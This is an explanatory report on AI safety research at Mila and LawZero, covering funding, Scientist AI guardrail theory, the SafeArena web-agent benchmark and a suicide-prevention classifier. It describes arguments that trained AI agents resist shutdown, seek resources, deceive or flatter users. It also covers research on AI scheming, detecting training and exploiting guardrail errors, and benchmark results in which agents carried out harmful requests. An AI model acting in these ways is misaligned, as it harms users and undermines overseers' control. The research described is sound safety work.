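# AI safety research at Mila and the safety community around it

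## How did AI safety become a subject at Mila, and how did hiring and funding follow?

Mila, the Quebec AI Institute, is a research centre in Montréal for machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, founded it in 1993. He helped develop deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies today's chatbots, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for that work. For most of Mila's history, its researchers tried to make such systems more capable. In 2023, Bengio began working on how to keep them from doing harm. Other researchers joined the effort, and donors and eventually two governments funded it.

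AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI. People at Mila use the term for work on catastrophic risks, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon, and on present harm to users, such as a chatbot making a distressed teenager feel worse. Bengio is mainly concerned with catastrophic risks, and most of the money that followed him into the field went to research on them.

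### How Mila is put together

Since 2017 Mila has been a partnership of the Université de Montréal and McGill University, with Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal. Most of its professors work for one of those four, and others come from Université Laval, the Université de Sherbrooke, the École de technologie supérieure and Concordia University. Professors who join Mila remain employed by their universities. A professor whose main research affiliation outside the university is Mila counts as a "core academic member". Each student has an affiliated professor as supervisor, and applicants apply by requesting supervision, as Mila's *Demandes de supervision* describes.

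Under this arrangement, nobody can order the institute to take up a new subject. A student who wants to work on safety needs a professor willing to supervise the work. Mila's leadership can influence research subjects mainly through membership. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Mila's Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won't*, for the Canadian business site The Logic, that the scientific director decides who may affiliate.

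Mila is also very large for an academic centre. According to its 2024–25 impact report, *Leading in a New Era*, Mila had 197 faculty members, 42 of whom had joined in the past year, and 1,222 student researchers as of October 2025. It had 657 research projects under way and had published 725 peer-reviewed articles in about a year. The projects Mila highlights include a search for new refrigerants, a model for reading satellite images and a study of how clinicians diagnose autism, as well as work on deepfakes and on why language models generate false information. A safety team of fifteen or twenty people is a small part of an institute that size, even if its leader is famous.

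### The grant of 2017

Mila had funding for safety research six years before Bengio changed direction. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, announced US$2.4 million over four years for technical research on the potential risks of advanced AI. Of this, US$1.6 million was for Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal, and US$800,000 was for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

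Open Philanthropy thought Mila was already fairly well funded and doubted that it could use much more money. Bengio said he could productively use US$400,000 a year for safety, Pineau and Precup estimated US$200,000 a year between them, and Open Philanthropy granted both amounts in full. These amounts are modest for one of the world's leading deep learning groups, which suggests that in 2017 Mila lacked people and ideas in safety more than money.

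Open Philanthropy wanted more good technical safety research and more researchers who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. The second aim was its main reason for funding Bengio. Many of the most talented researchers in the field spent time in his lab before moving to other universities or to companies, so students who became interested in safety there would take that interest elsewhere. For the same reason, the grant let Bengio change projects, and Open Philanthropy wanted the students to talk to its technical advisers and other grantees about which kinds of safety work were worth doing.

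Those advisers thought some parts of Bengio's proposed agenda were quite likely to be valuable but had reservations about others. Open Philanthropy did not say which. The disagreement did not worry it much, because it expected disagreement in so young a field, and it said the grant would be worthwhile even if Bengio did exactly what he had proposed. But the disagreement would affect whether it renewed the grant in 2020. It was likely to renew if the advisers and others in the field thought the research was going well, and if it and Bengio had come to better understand each other's views on why the work mattered. It was unlikely to do so if Bengio spent half or more of the money on directions it did not find promising.

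It is hard to tell whether the grant passed that test. Open Philanthropy later granted Mila US$2 million over two years for safety research, but its two-sentence notice gives no date and names no professor or project. This grant could be the renewal, or it could equally be early money for the team that became LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio launched in 2025, since Open Philanthropy was also one of that team's donors. Open Philanthropy also paid US$50,000 for a workshop on human-level AI at Mila, led by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor from Berkeley.

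### Bengio's turn and the first recruits

Bengio dates the change to 2023, and in *Introducing LawZero* traces the new organisation to "the new scientific direction I undertook" that year, after seeing how quickly private laboratories were moving towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) while nobody knew how to keep such systems from harming people. According to Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Bengio tried ChatGPT in early 2023 and was impressed by its command of language but alarmed by the pace of improvement it implied. He then became the lead signatory of an open letter that asked companies to halt work on their most powerful models for six months, but the companies did not stop. Neither account credits the 2017 grant with a role in the change, so the grant seems to have made safety a permitted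 subject at Mila but not a central one.

Hiring began with a recruitment notice on Bengio's website. In it he referred to a keynote from the Alignment Workshop in New Orleans in December 2023, so the 2020 date given in some listings cannot be right. Bengio wanted postdocs, research engineers and research scientists to work on "AI alignment with probabilistic safety guarantees". Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A probabilistic guarantee is a calculated limit on how likely the system is to cause harm, rather than a record of good behaviour in tests.

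That goal shaped the list of skills. Applicants were to have strength across three fields:

- mathematics, especially probability
- machine learning, especially transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and amortized inference, in which a network learns to approximate a whole family of probability calculations so that nobody has to work each one out afresh
- software engineering, especially for training large networks

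They were also to be "motivated by the AI-driven existential risks". Bengio separately sought a mathematician to help lead Mila's research on probabilistic inference and on GFlowNets, networks that learn to generate candidate answers in proportion to how well each scores. He named three uses for that work: safety, AI for science, and "system 2" deep learning, meaning slow and deliberate reasoning by machine. So the safety programme grew out of methods the lab already had.

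The team that formed around the programme took the name Safe AI for Humanity, or SAIFH. Its advertisement for a machine learning researcher at Mila (*Chercheur.se en apprentissage automatique*) asked for much the same kind of person. SAIFH was working on "guaranteed safe" AI, which it described as approaches that keep a system reliable, predictable and in line with human intentions even as it grows more capable and autonomous. The team thought the promising approaches depended on a hard inference problem in high-dimensional probabilistic graphical models. These models represent the world as many uncertain quantities, with links between those that affect each other's probabilities. Inference means working out how probable some quantities are after observing others, and it is hard because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly as quantities are added. The advertisement referred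 candidates to an early 2025 paper in which Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

These criteria were narrow because SAIFH wanted people for one long-term technical project with uncertain prospects. Many safety researchers elsewhere attack existing language models, test them for dangerous abilities or study their internal workings. A skilled chatbot tester who knew little probability theory would have been a poor fit for SAIFH.

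### A professor and a federal institute

Bengio's team consisted of staff he had gathered himself. Faculty posts last longer and bring students with them, and the clearest sign of change in faculty hiring is David Krueger, who joined the Université de Montréal and Mila in November 2024. Krueger had earned his doctorate at Mila before teaching at the University of Cambridge. Open Philanthropy had this sort of career in mind in 2017, whether or not its grant paid for any of Krueger's.

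Mila's *Professor David Scott Krueger Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair* lists Krueger as an assistant professor and core academic member who studies how alignment can fail, manipulation by algorithms, interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained network), robustness, and how AI systems learn and generalise. It names human extinction as a risk and includes public awareness, governance and the defence of human rights in the work, alongside technical research. The chair provides stable funding for research and for training students. It comes from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that uses federal money to attract and keep leading AI researchers. Mila counted 14 renewed chairs and one new one in its 2024–25 report, and the new one was probably Krueger's.

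Krueger has since founded Evitable, a nonprofit that tries to inform and organise the public about the risks of AI, and is on leave for 2026. Although he is one of 197 professors, his absence matters for students because admission depends on individual supervisors, and few at Mila have catastrophic risk as their main subject.

In November 2024, the federal government also launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) at Mila. Although the launch was at Mila, CAISI is part of the federal department of innovation, and scientists at CIFAR help to lead its research, as BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported. Mila's firmest link to CAISI is Catherine Régis, a professor at the Université de Montréal. Mila announced that she had become co-chair of the CAISI research programme at CIFAR.

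Mila's announcement of the launch cited C$2.4 billion, but that was the whole AI package in the 2024 federal budget, and C$2 billion of it was for computing power. CAISI's own share was C$50 million over five years, which has to serve the whole country and some partners abroad. They include CAISI's British counterpart, to which it pledged C$1 million for joint research. As co-chair, Régis has a say in what the programme studies, but that does not make CAISI a funder of Mila in the way that Open Philanthropy was.

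### LawZero leaves and Mila changes director

According to Patriquin, Bengio began work on what would become LawZero in the spring of 2024. LawZero launched publicly on 3 June 2025 and announced a technical team of more than 15 researchers (LawZero, 2025). Mila had incubated the organisation and remained its "operating partner". Donors during incubation included the Future of Life Institute (the group behind the 2023 open letter), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

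LawZero's stated purpose was to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives, and it chose to be a nonprofit to avoid pressure from markets and governments. That does not fully explain why the team had to leave Mila, which is also a nonprofit. Mila, however, has obligations that LawZero does not. In 2024–25 it had 176 partner organisations, a network of 53 start-ups and nearly two hundred professors with their own agendas. An organisation with one purpose can devote all its fundraising, engineers and computers to a single research programme, and Bengio's programme needed them.

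In practice, LawZero has stayed close to Mila. It works on the second floor of Mila's headquarters in the Mile-Ex neighbourhood, and Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, came from Mila in late 2025.

In March 2025 Bengio announced that he would move from scientific director of Mila to scientific adviser, to have more time for safety research and international policy. Laurent Charlin served as interim director from April to September. Hugo Larochelle, a former doctoral student of Bengio's who had led Google's AI research laboratory in Montréal, then took over. Both successors had long ties to Mila, Charlin as one of its lead professors in 2017 and Larochelle as an associate member.

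Larochelle, Mila's new director, has different priorities from Bengio's. In the November 2025 interview with Hemmadi, Larochelle wanted more professors and students to take up "AI and x", meaning research that joins AI to another field such as ecology, chemistry or medicine. Larochelle also saw openings for universities in areas that interest companies less, such as training methods that use far less energy and systems that keep learning after their initial training, and wanted to promote AI literacy and responsible adoption. The article does not mention safety. One newspaper interview is weak evidence, since the reporter chooses what to print, and Larochelle also signed the foreword to an impact report that gave LawZero prominent attention. In 2025 Mila also opened an AI Safety Studio, a team that builds safety tools. Still, Larochelle decides which professors may join Mila, and used an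 early interview about its future to discuss other subjects.

### Where the money went

LawZero launched with about US$30 million from philanthropic donors (Fortune, 2025), and a major grant from the Gates Foundation followed within months. By February 2026 LawZero was seeking much more money. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that it planned to have over 200 staff and that the Canadian government had promised in a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer". That month Canada and Germany also signed a joint declaration on AI, which named LawZero's kind of work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In July LawZero had roughly 40 staff. Sam Ramadori, who runs it with Bengio, told Patriquin that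 the number could reach 100 within a year and well over 300 later.

On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a joint commitment by Canada and Germany of up to C$300 million at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montréal that Mila had helped to organise the year before. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reported that LawZero had "secured" C$300 million, but that figure is the maximum. On 3 November, after ministers of the two countries met in Berlin, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada still referred to "announcements" to invest (*Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships*, 2026). The money is meant to pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing facility in Canada, which LawZero will set up with the data-centre companies Hypertec and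 5C. Mila had announced a C$250 million research hub with the same two companies a year earlier.

| Funder | Amount | Year | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | US$1.6 million over four years | 2017 | Bengio and co-investigators, Université de Montréal |
| Open Philanthropy | US$800,000 over four years | 2017 | Pineau and Precup, McGill |
| Open Philanthropy | US$2 million over two years | undated | Mila |
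| Donors to Mila | nearly $2 million | 2024–25 | Bengio's work on safety and public policy |
| Philanthropic donors | about US$30 million | by June 2025 | LawZero |
| Canada and Germany | up to C$300 million | 2026 | LawZero |

Grants and donations to Mila itself total between six and seven million dollars over about eight years, ignoring the difference between the two currencies. The true total is higher, because this figure excludes Krueger's chair and any funding won by individual professors. LawZero could receive many times that six to seven million from two governments alone.

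Public money on this scale is also in tension with one of LawZero's reasons for being founded. In June 2025 it wanted insulation from "market and government pressures". On one page of its website, LawZero now thanks "government partners", claims insulation only from market pressures, and lists support from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Government funding does not necessarily distort the research, and Bengio's programme needs more computing power than most charities could pay for. But LawZero now depends on the continued goodwill of two governments, both of which have presented it as part of a push for national self-reliance in AI.

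## What have Mila's safety researchers studied, and what did they find?

Safety research at Mila has two main parts. Bengio's group has developed the theory of Scientist AI, the proposed system that would predict without pursuing goals, and this work has received most of the money. Most of the measurements come from experiments that other professors and their students run on existing language models. Both parts belong to a much larger body of research at Mila. Mila (2026) announced that its researchers would present over 90 papers at the main conference of NeurIPS 2026, one of the largest meetings in machine learning.

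### The professors and their projects

R10, the AI safety group of IVADO (a research consortium of Québec universities), is the best guide to who works on what. IVADO's *Accelerating Safe AI* names sixteen professors on twelve projects and sets out three lines of research: unsafe behaviour and bias in language models, interpretability, and safety where several AI agents interact. An agent is a program that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, such as filling in a web form to place an order. IVADO does not assign the projects to the three lines, but most are easy to place by subject.

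| Line of research | Projects | Professors |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour and bias | Bias in language models; weaknesses of web agents; robust autonomous agents | Aaron Courville, Gauthier Gidel, Chris Pal, Siva Reddy |
| Interpretability | Faithful self-explanations; symbolic models; visualising explanation tools; transparent instruments; guarantees for interpretable reasoning | Yoshua Bengio, Nora Boulahia-Cuppens, Sarath Chandar, Christian Gagné, Pascal Germain, Foutse Khomh, Tegan Maharaj, Chris Pal, Dhanya Sridhar |
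| Several agents | Robust multi-agent learning | Aaron Courville, Audrey Durand, Dhanya Sridhar |
| No obvious line | Efficient probabilistic inference; replication of AI "scheming"; graph-based reasoning | Yoshua Bengio, David Krueger, Reihaneh Rabbany, Siamak Ravanbakhsh |

Bengio, Krueger and Reddy publish from Mila, and many of the others belong to it too. But R10 is an IVADO group, not a Mila team, so a project on this list is not necessarily Mila's work. Five projects concern interpretability and only one clearly concerns several agents, although companies now run agents in large teams.

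Most of these projects deal with faults in current systems. The clearest exception is Krueger's attempt to replicate AI "scheming", in which a system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. IVADO lists the project without results. A careful replication would also be useful to Bengio's group, because its case for Scientist AI relies partly on other laboratories' reports that models deceived people in experiments.

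### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made that case at length in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Twelve of the thirteen authors gave Mila as an affiliation. The group traces the danger to how companies train their models. A model first learns to imitate human writing, which includes plenty of lying and self-protection. Developers then reward it for answers people like or for reaching a goal. A capable system that pursues almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off and to gain resources, since both help it succeed. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* applies the same reasoning to ordinary chatbots, arguing that they flatter users because developers train them to please.

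Bengio and colleagues say that to be a dangerous agent, an AI must have intelligence, goals, and the ability to affect the world. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would affect the world only through the probabilities it reports.

It would have two components, a world model and an inference machine. The world model would generate theories that explain the available data in terms of cause and effect, and weight each theory by how plausible it was at the start and how well it fits the data. This Bayesian reasoning is meant to keep several explanations under consideration until the evidence distinguishes between them. The inference machine would take a question and a possible answer, and use the weighted theories to estimate the probability that the answer is true. A neural network would learn to approximate this calculation.

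If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the training data, a normal language model learns that people write such things. Scientist AI would record that somebody wrote the sentence, and treat its truth as a separate, unobserved fact with its own probability. It would therefore try to explain lies in the data instead of copying them.

Bengio and colleagues proposed using Scientist AI to help scientists, to help build more capable AI safely, and to check the actions of agents. In the third use, an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the system blocks it if the estimate is above a set limit. They planned to build an early version of this guardrail by adapting an existing language model. The full version would need a model trained from scratch, because an adapted one could keep behavior it learned from imitation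 and reward.

### The cautious rule

The simplest way to estimate the risk of an action is to average over the theories. Before the full proposal appeared, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues looked for a safer method in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), because the average could understate the risk when the correct theory predicts harm but has little weight. Four of the paper's seven authors listed Mila as an affiliation.

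Suppose that an agent proposes an action and three theories are still in play. The numbers are invented.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The average risk is the sum of the last column, 0.111, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.2 would allow the action. The cautious rule instead uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product of weight and harm. That theory is C, and its estimate of 0.9 is above the limit, so the guardrail would block the action.

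Bengio and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the harm estimate this rule uses is at least as high as the true risk. The rule picks the theory with the largest product of weight and harm estimate, so that theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's. With enough data, no theory has more weight than the true one, so the chosen theory's harm estimate must be at least as high as the true theory's.

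Before that point the rule can fail badly. With weights of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01 instead, B has the largest product, so the rule reports a risk of 0.05. If C is true, the real risk is 0.9. The theorem implies that such failures eventually stop, but does not establish when. It also assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. An agent that learns as it goes breaks the last assumption, because its changing behaviour changes what it observes.

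For that situation, they proved a bound for a different rule. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it has kept. In the first example, the rule keeps C if α is 0.1 or less. To be 95% sure that the bound always holds, the user must set α below 0.05 times the true theory's weight before any data came in. If the three theories started out equally plausible, α has to be below about 0.017, so the rule keeps C and the result is again a refusal.

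They tried both rules in a small simulated game. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards, and an "explosion" ended the game if a reward was too high. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 turns, the second rule with a low α blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were common. The first rule was about as restrictive as the second with a low α. Even a guardrail given the true risks did poorly when it allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of explosion, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each would give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

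So the mathematics supports a guardrail that rarely underestimates harm but is still too cautious for people to want to use. Bengio and colleagues listed this excessive caution first among the open problems. They also asked how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimates, which matters because a real guardrail would only approximate these calculations.

### Objections to Scientist AI

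A user can easily turn a predictor into an agent by asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. Bengio and colleagues raised this problem in 2025. They proposed having a second copy of Scientist AI check questions and answers and block the dangerous ones, but conceded that technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties. This concession is important because whoever controls the whole system can remove the check.

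A predictor might also develop goals during training that nobody intended. To address this, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) proposed a requirement called consequence-invariance in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Developers must never reward, penalise or select a predictor according to what happens after people use its predictions. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, so it gains nothing during training by influencing the world, though it can still predict the effects of its own answers.

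From this they derived a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible predictors are sorted into groups with about the same training error, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training favours some predictors over others. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a serious catastrophe would require many wrong answers that are unlikely to fit together by chance. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences.

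The result depends on whether the two numbers being multiplied really are small, which the paper argues for but does not measure. Training might favour dangerous predictors for some reason unrelated to reward. The authors allow for such accidental correlations, but have to assume that they are limited. They also concede that a predictor could hold beliefs that it cannot put into words, which an auditor reading its explanations would miss. They give requirements, but no finished algorithm, for the step that separates facts from people's claims.

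Another objection is that a system that only predicts will be less useful than an agent, so companies will keep building agents. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues answered that good predictions are enough to design scientific experiments, and that a guardrail would let people use agents more safely. In 2026 they added that developers could put any agency they need into separate code, which people can inspect and the predictor can check. This makes the system more useful by making it more like an agent, but the theorem covers only the predictor, not the safety of agents built on top of it, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several predictors. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger design that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

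The guardrail also has a practical problem. Bengio and colleagues require it to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero would have to keep pace with companies that have far more money. It isn't yet clear whether the guardrail would be useful, because there is no working product. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic November 2026 article, reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

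The article's attribution of Scientist AI to Mila is out of date. The 2026 paper has sixteen authors, of whom ten listed LawZero as an affiliation and only three listed Mila.

### Harmful requests to web agents

Several researchers still at Mila study the agents that companies already sell. In *SafeArena*, Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models that operate a web browser would carry out harmful requests. Seven of the nine authors were at Mila, and most of those seven were also at McGill. The other two worked at Anthropic and ServiceNow Research.

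They built 250 harmful tasks, 50 each for misinformation, illegal activity, harassment, cybercrime and social bias. The agents worked on realistic copies of a discussion forum, an online shop, a code-sharing site and a shop management system. Each harmful task had a matching harmless task that called for similar skills, such as sending the shop's owner a thank-you note instead of a threat. Comparing the two helps distinguish an agent that refuses to do harm from one that is bad at using websites.

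Safety training for conversation carried over poorly to web tasks. Llama 3.2 refused only 11.4% of the harmful tasks but completed few tasks of any kind, so Tur and colleagues also calculated a safety score. The score is the percentage of an agent's completed harmless tasks for which it did not complete the harmful twin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 55.0, and refused 64% of harmful requests. Qwen2-VL scored 21.5 and refused almost none. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.2 scored between 31 and 36.

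GPT-4o completed 22.8% of the harmful tasks (57 of 250) and 34.4% of the harmless ones, according to the paper's conclusion. The abstract and introduction instead give 34.7% for the harmful tasks, which is the paper's best-known result. The introduction applies that figure to all 250 tasks, but 34.7% of 250 is not a whole number. It does match 52 of the 150 harmful tasks that the researchers wrote by hand (a language model helped write the other 100), so 22.8% is the better figure for the whole benchmark.

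All the requests were openly harmful, so a separate filter might catch many of them before they reached the agent. The automatic scoring could miss harm that took an unexpected form, such as an abusive message posted on the wrong page. Companies have since replaced the 2024 models, so the percentages no longer apply to the agents people use. The paired tasks would work just as well on newer models.

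### Where hallucinations come from

Language models sometimes confidently state false or invented things, which researchers call hallucination. In *From Noise to Narrative* (2025), Suresh, Joseph and colleagues looked for the origins of hallucination inside the model. All five authors were at Mila, and one was also at Meta AI.

Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activity in one layer of a model as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers look at which inputs activate a feature most strongly. If those inputs have something in common, such as showing the same kind of animal, the researchers treat the feature as a concept the model uses.

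The group first gave an image model 1.3 million pictures of random noise and trained autoencoders on its internal activity. Although the pictures had no meaning, many of the resulting features matched recognisable concepts when the researchers tested them on real photographs. Adding some of these features to the model's activity made it label unrelated pictures with the matching concept.

They then scrambled ordinary images and text, which activated more concepts in the model than the intact versions did. Shuffling small patches of an image activated up to 38 extra concepts on average, and shuffling single words activated up to 81. The effect was strongest in the middle layers.

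In the last experiment, Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, summarised 1,006 articles, and another program scored each summary for unfaithfulness from 0 to 1. The researchers tried to predict that score before Gemma wrote the summary, using the concepts active while it read the article. Predictions from the best layer explained about 27% of the variation in scores and correctly placed summaries above or below the median 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers switched off the ten most predictive concepts, the average score of the worst quarter of summaries fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

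This is good evidence that a model's activity while it reads can help predict whether it will hallucinate, but weaker evidence about the cause. The last experiment used normal articles, not scrambled text, so it does not directly show that confusion about the input leads to hallucination. If the output varies by chance, a group chosen for extreme scores will also tend to score less extremely on a second try, which could account for part of the fall from 0.91. A score of 0.72 is still poor. The language models had at most about two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Suresh and colleagues left open whether much larger models behave the same way.

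### How a model keeps track of what it learned when

*Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) found that a model can distinguish information it learned recently from information it learned earlier. This may make further training less effective at changing what a model believes, for example when developers want to correct an error. Krueger is the only author from Mila and the other two are at Cambridge, so this is at most partly Mila's work.

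The researchers further trained a small version of Meta's Llama model in six stages. Each stage used facts about a different set of famous people, whose names were replaced with random made-up ones so that the model could not draw on its earlier training about them. The researchers then asked the model about these names and recorded its internal activity. When they averaged this activity for each stage and plotted the six averages along a suitable direction, the points formed a nearly straight line in the order of training.

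A simple classifier using only the model's activity could distinguish names from the first and last stages with over 90% accuracy, including names not used to train the classifier. With more varied text and more natural names, accuracy was about 80%. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart. The researchers also trained the model to report a name's stage, and it was right about 80% of the time for names left out of that extra training.

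The signal was hard to remove. After Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the classifier still scored about 63%, against 50% for guessing. Recency does not seem to fully explain this result, since the model had by then trained on all six sets equally recently. It is part of the explanation, though, because training on one old set again moved that set to the recent end of the line. Other models gave similar results, including one with eight billion parameters.

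The experiments show that the information is there and that a model can learn to use it, but not that models use it unprompted, for instance to discount a correction because it came late. The six stages are also much tidier than the training of a commercial model. LawZero has taken up the related question of whether a model could detect that it is being trained. One possible clue is dropout, a technique developers have used during training that randomly switches off parts of a network.

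## What does Mila's AI Safety Studio build, and how well does it work?

Mila's AI Safety Studio works mainly on present harm to users, especially young people. It has released a guardrail, a small program that checks whether a chatbot's reply encourages suicide or gives instructions for it. This is much simpler than Bengio's guardrail for agents, which is still mostly theory.

### Why Mila set up the Studio

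In the summer of 2025 Mila started three studios, for safety, humanity and the climate. University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer* says their job is to turn academic research into tools for use outside universities. Simona Gandrabur, who heads the safety studio, joined Mila that summer and proposed redirecting its research towards the harm chatbots do to users' mental health. "I couldn't not work on this problem," she said in BetaKit's *Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact*.

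By then, some people's delusions had reportedly worsened over months of conversation with chatbots that kept agreeing with them. The family of Adam Raine, an American teenager, sued OpenAI after his suicide, alleging that long conversations with its chatbot had deepened his distress. Gandrabur puts much of the blame on design. In Bell's *Why safer GenAI starts with solutions made by youth, for youth*, she argued that developers want people to use chatbots as long and as often as possible, so chatbots give answers that users like and rarely challenge them.

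Mila launched the Studio publicly on 10 October 2025, World Mental Health Day. Mila (2025) credited funding for the Studio to the "Canadian Institute for Safe AI", which most likely means CAISI, the federal safety institute. If so, the federal government pays for at least part of the Studio's work. Mila called the funding public but did not give an amount.

The Studio's three priorities are guardrails, multi-turn benchmarking and alignment. So far, only the guardrail work seems to have produced a finished tool. Multi-turn benchmarking tests a chatbot over a whole conversation instead of on single questions. Gandrabur told BetaKit that the biggest difficulty was finding real conversations that show how users drift towards psychosis. Mila does not appear to have announced a finished benchmark or any results from the Studio's alignment research. At the launch, Mila also promised risk-assessment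 tools, developed with mental health specialists, and compliance frameworks for companies and public bodies.

### The suicide prevention guardrail

Mila's partner on the guardrail is ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit founded in 2025 that gives away safety software. The two signed an agreement in Paris in May 2026, during a meeting of G7 digital ministers. They began with youth safety and intend to address violent extremism and child sexual exploitation next, according to Mila (2026). On 9 July they released the suicide prevention guardrail in beta.

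The guardrail checks each chatbot reply separately, without access to the user's messages or earlier replies. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes it as a fine-tuned BERT model. BERT is a type of small language model, introduced by Google in 2018, that first learns by predicting missing words in large amounts of text. To turn it into a classifier, developers add a final layer that produces a score, then train the model on examples labelled harmful or harmless until harmful text reliably scores higher.

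Mila trained its classifier on synthetic examples written by a language model. It published the prompts it used to generate them, so other developers can reproduce the data or adapt it to another language. They can also download the classifier and use it for free.

The classifier scores each reply and flags it if the score is above a threshold that the developer sets. The developer's own software then has to handle the flagged reply. Gandrabur told La Presse Canadienne that developers could filter the reply or change it (Le Journal de Joliette, 2026). The guardrail cannot yet suggest a safer reply, although ROOST and Mila want to add this. At the launch, Mila aimed to redirect users to public health services within a year, but for now developers have to build that part themselves.

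The classifier can run on an ordinary processor because it is small and runs only once per reply. The original BERT models had 110 million and 340 million parameters, compared with billions for most chatbots. A BERT classifier processes the finished reply in one pass and produces a score, whereas a chatbot runs its very large network again for each piece of text it writes. A small company can add the check without renting expensive graphics chips or making users wait noticeably longer.

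ROOST reported that the classifier had an F1 score of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples kept out of training. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful replies that the classifier catches. ROOST also reported recall of about 0.89 on a smaller set of indirect and coded cases that people wrote, so the classifier missed roughly one harmful reply in nine.

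The score of 0.99 is weak evidence of how well the classifier works in real use. The test examples were synthetic, like the training examples, so a classifier could score well by learning the generator's writing style. The handwritten cases are a better test, but they are few and deliberately difficult, so the classifier may not score 0.89 in real conversations either. ROOST and Mila acknowledge that they still have to show the classifier works on real chatbot output.

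### Missed cases and false alarms

Even an accurate filter can raise far more false alarms than correct flags if harmful replies are rare. In an invented example, 1 reply in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In 100,000 replies, the filter would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raise 1,998 false alarms, so about 1 flag in 23 would be correct. If half the replies in a test set were harmful, about 98% of the same filter's flags would be correct.

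A developer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the filter will then miss more harmful replies. The table includes another invented example, with a higher threshold, in which the filter catches 70% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless ones.

| Threshold | Harmful replies caught | Harmful replies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 10 | 1,998 |
| High | 70 | 30 | about 200 |

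The right setting depends on what the developer does with a flag. Adding a helpline number to a harmless reply barely disrupts the conversation, so the low threshold might be fine. Blocking the reply is more disruptive. With a 2% false-alarm rate, a user would have a 64% chance of having at least one of 50 harmless replies blocked, if the errors were independent.

University Affairs reported that the Studio planned to review the project after a year, looking at how much distress its filters correctly detected and how often they raised false alarms. ROOST's announcement gives the guardrail's recall but not its false-alarm rate. It also reports that the guardrail has consistently higher recall than general-purpose filters on suicide assistance. This comparison is hard to interpret without each filter's false-alarm rate, because a filter that flagged every reply would have perfect recall.

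### The March hackathon

Four months before the release, Mila held a national hackathon on chatbots and youth mental health with the telecoms company Bell, the computing company Buzz HPC and Kids Help Phone, a Canadian helpline for young people. Mila (2026) said the aim was to design, test and document safeguards for young people's conversations with chatbots. The hackathon ran from 16 to 23 March 2026 and drew 333 participants in 80 teams, according to Mila's *Building Safer AI for Youth Mental Health*. The judges scored technical performance, a written report and a live presentation, and three teams shared C$10,000.

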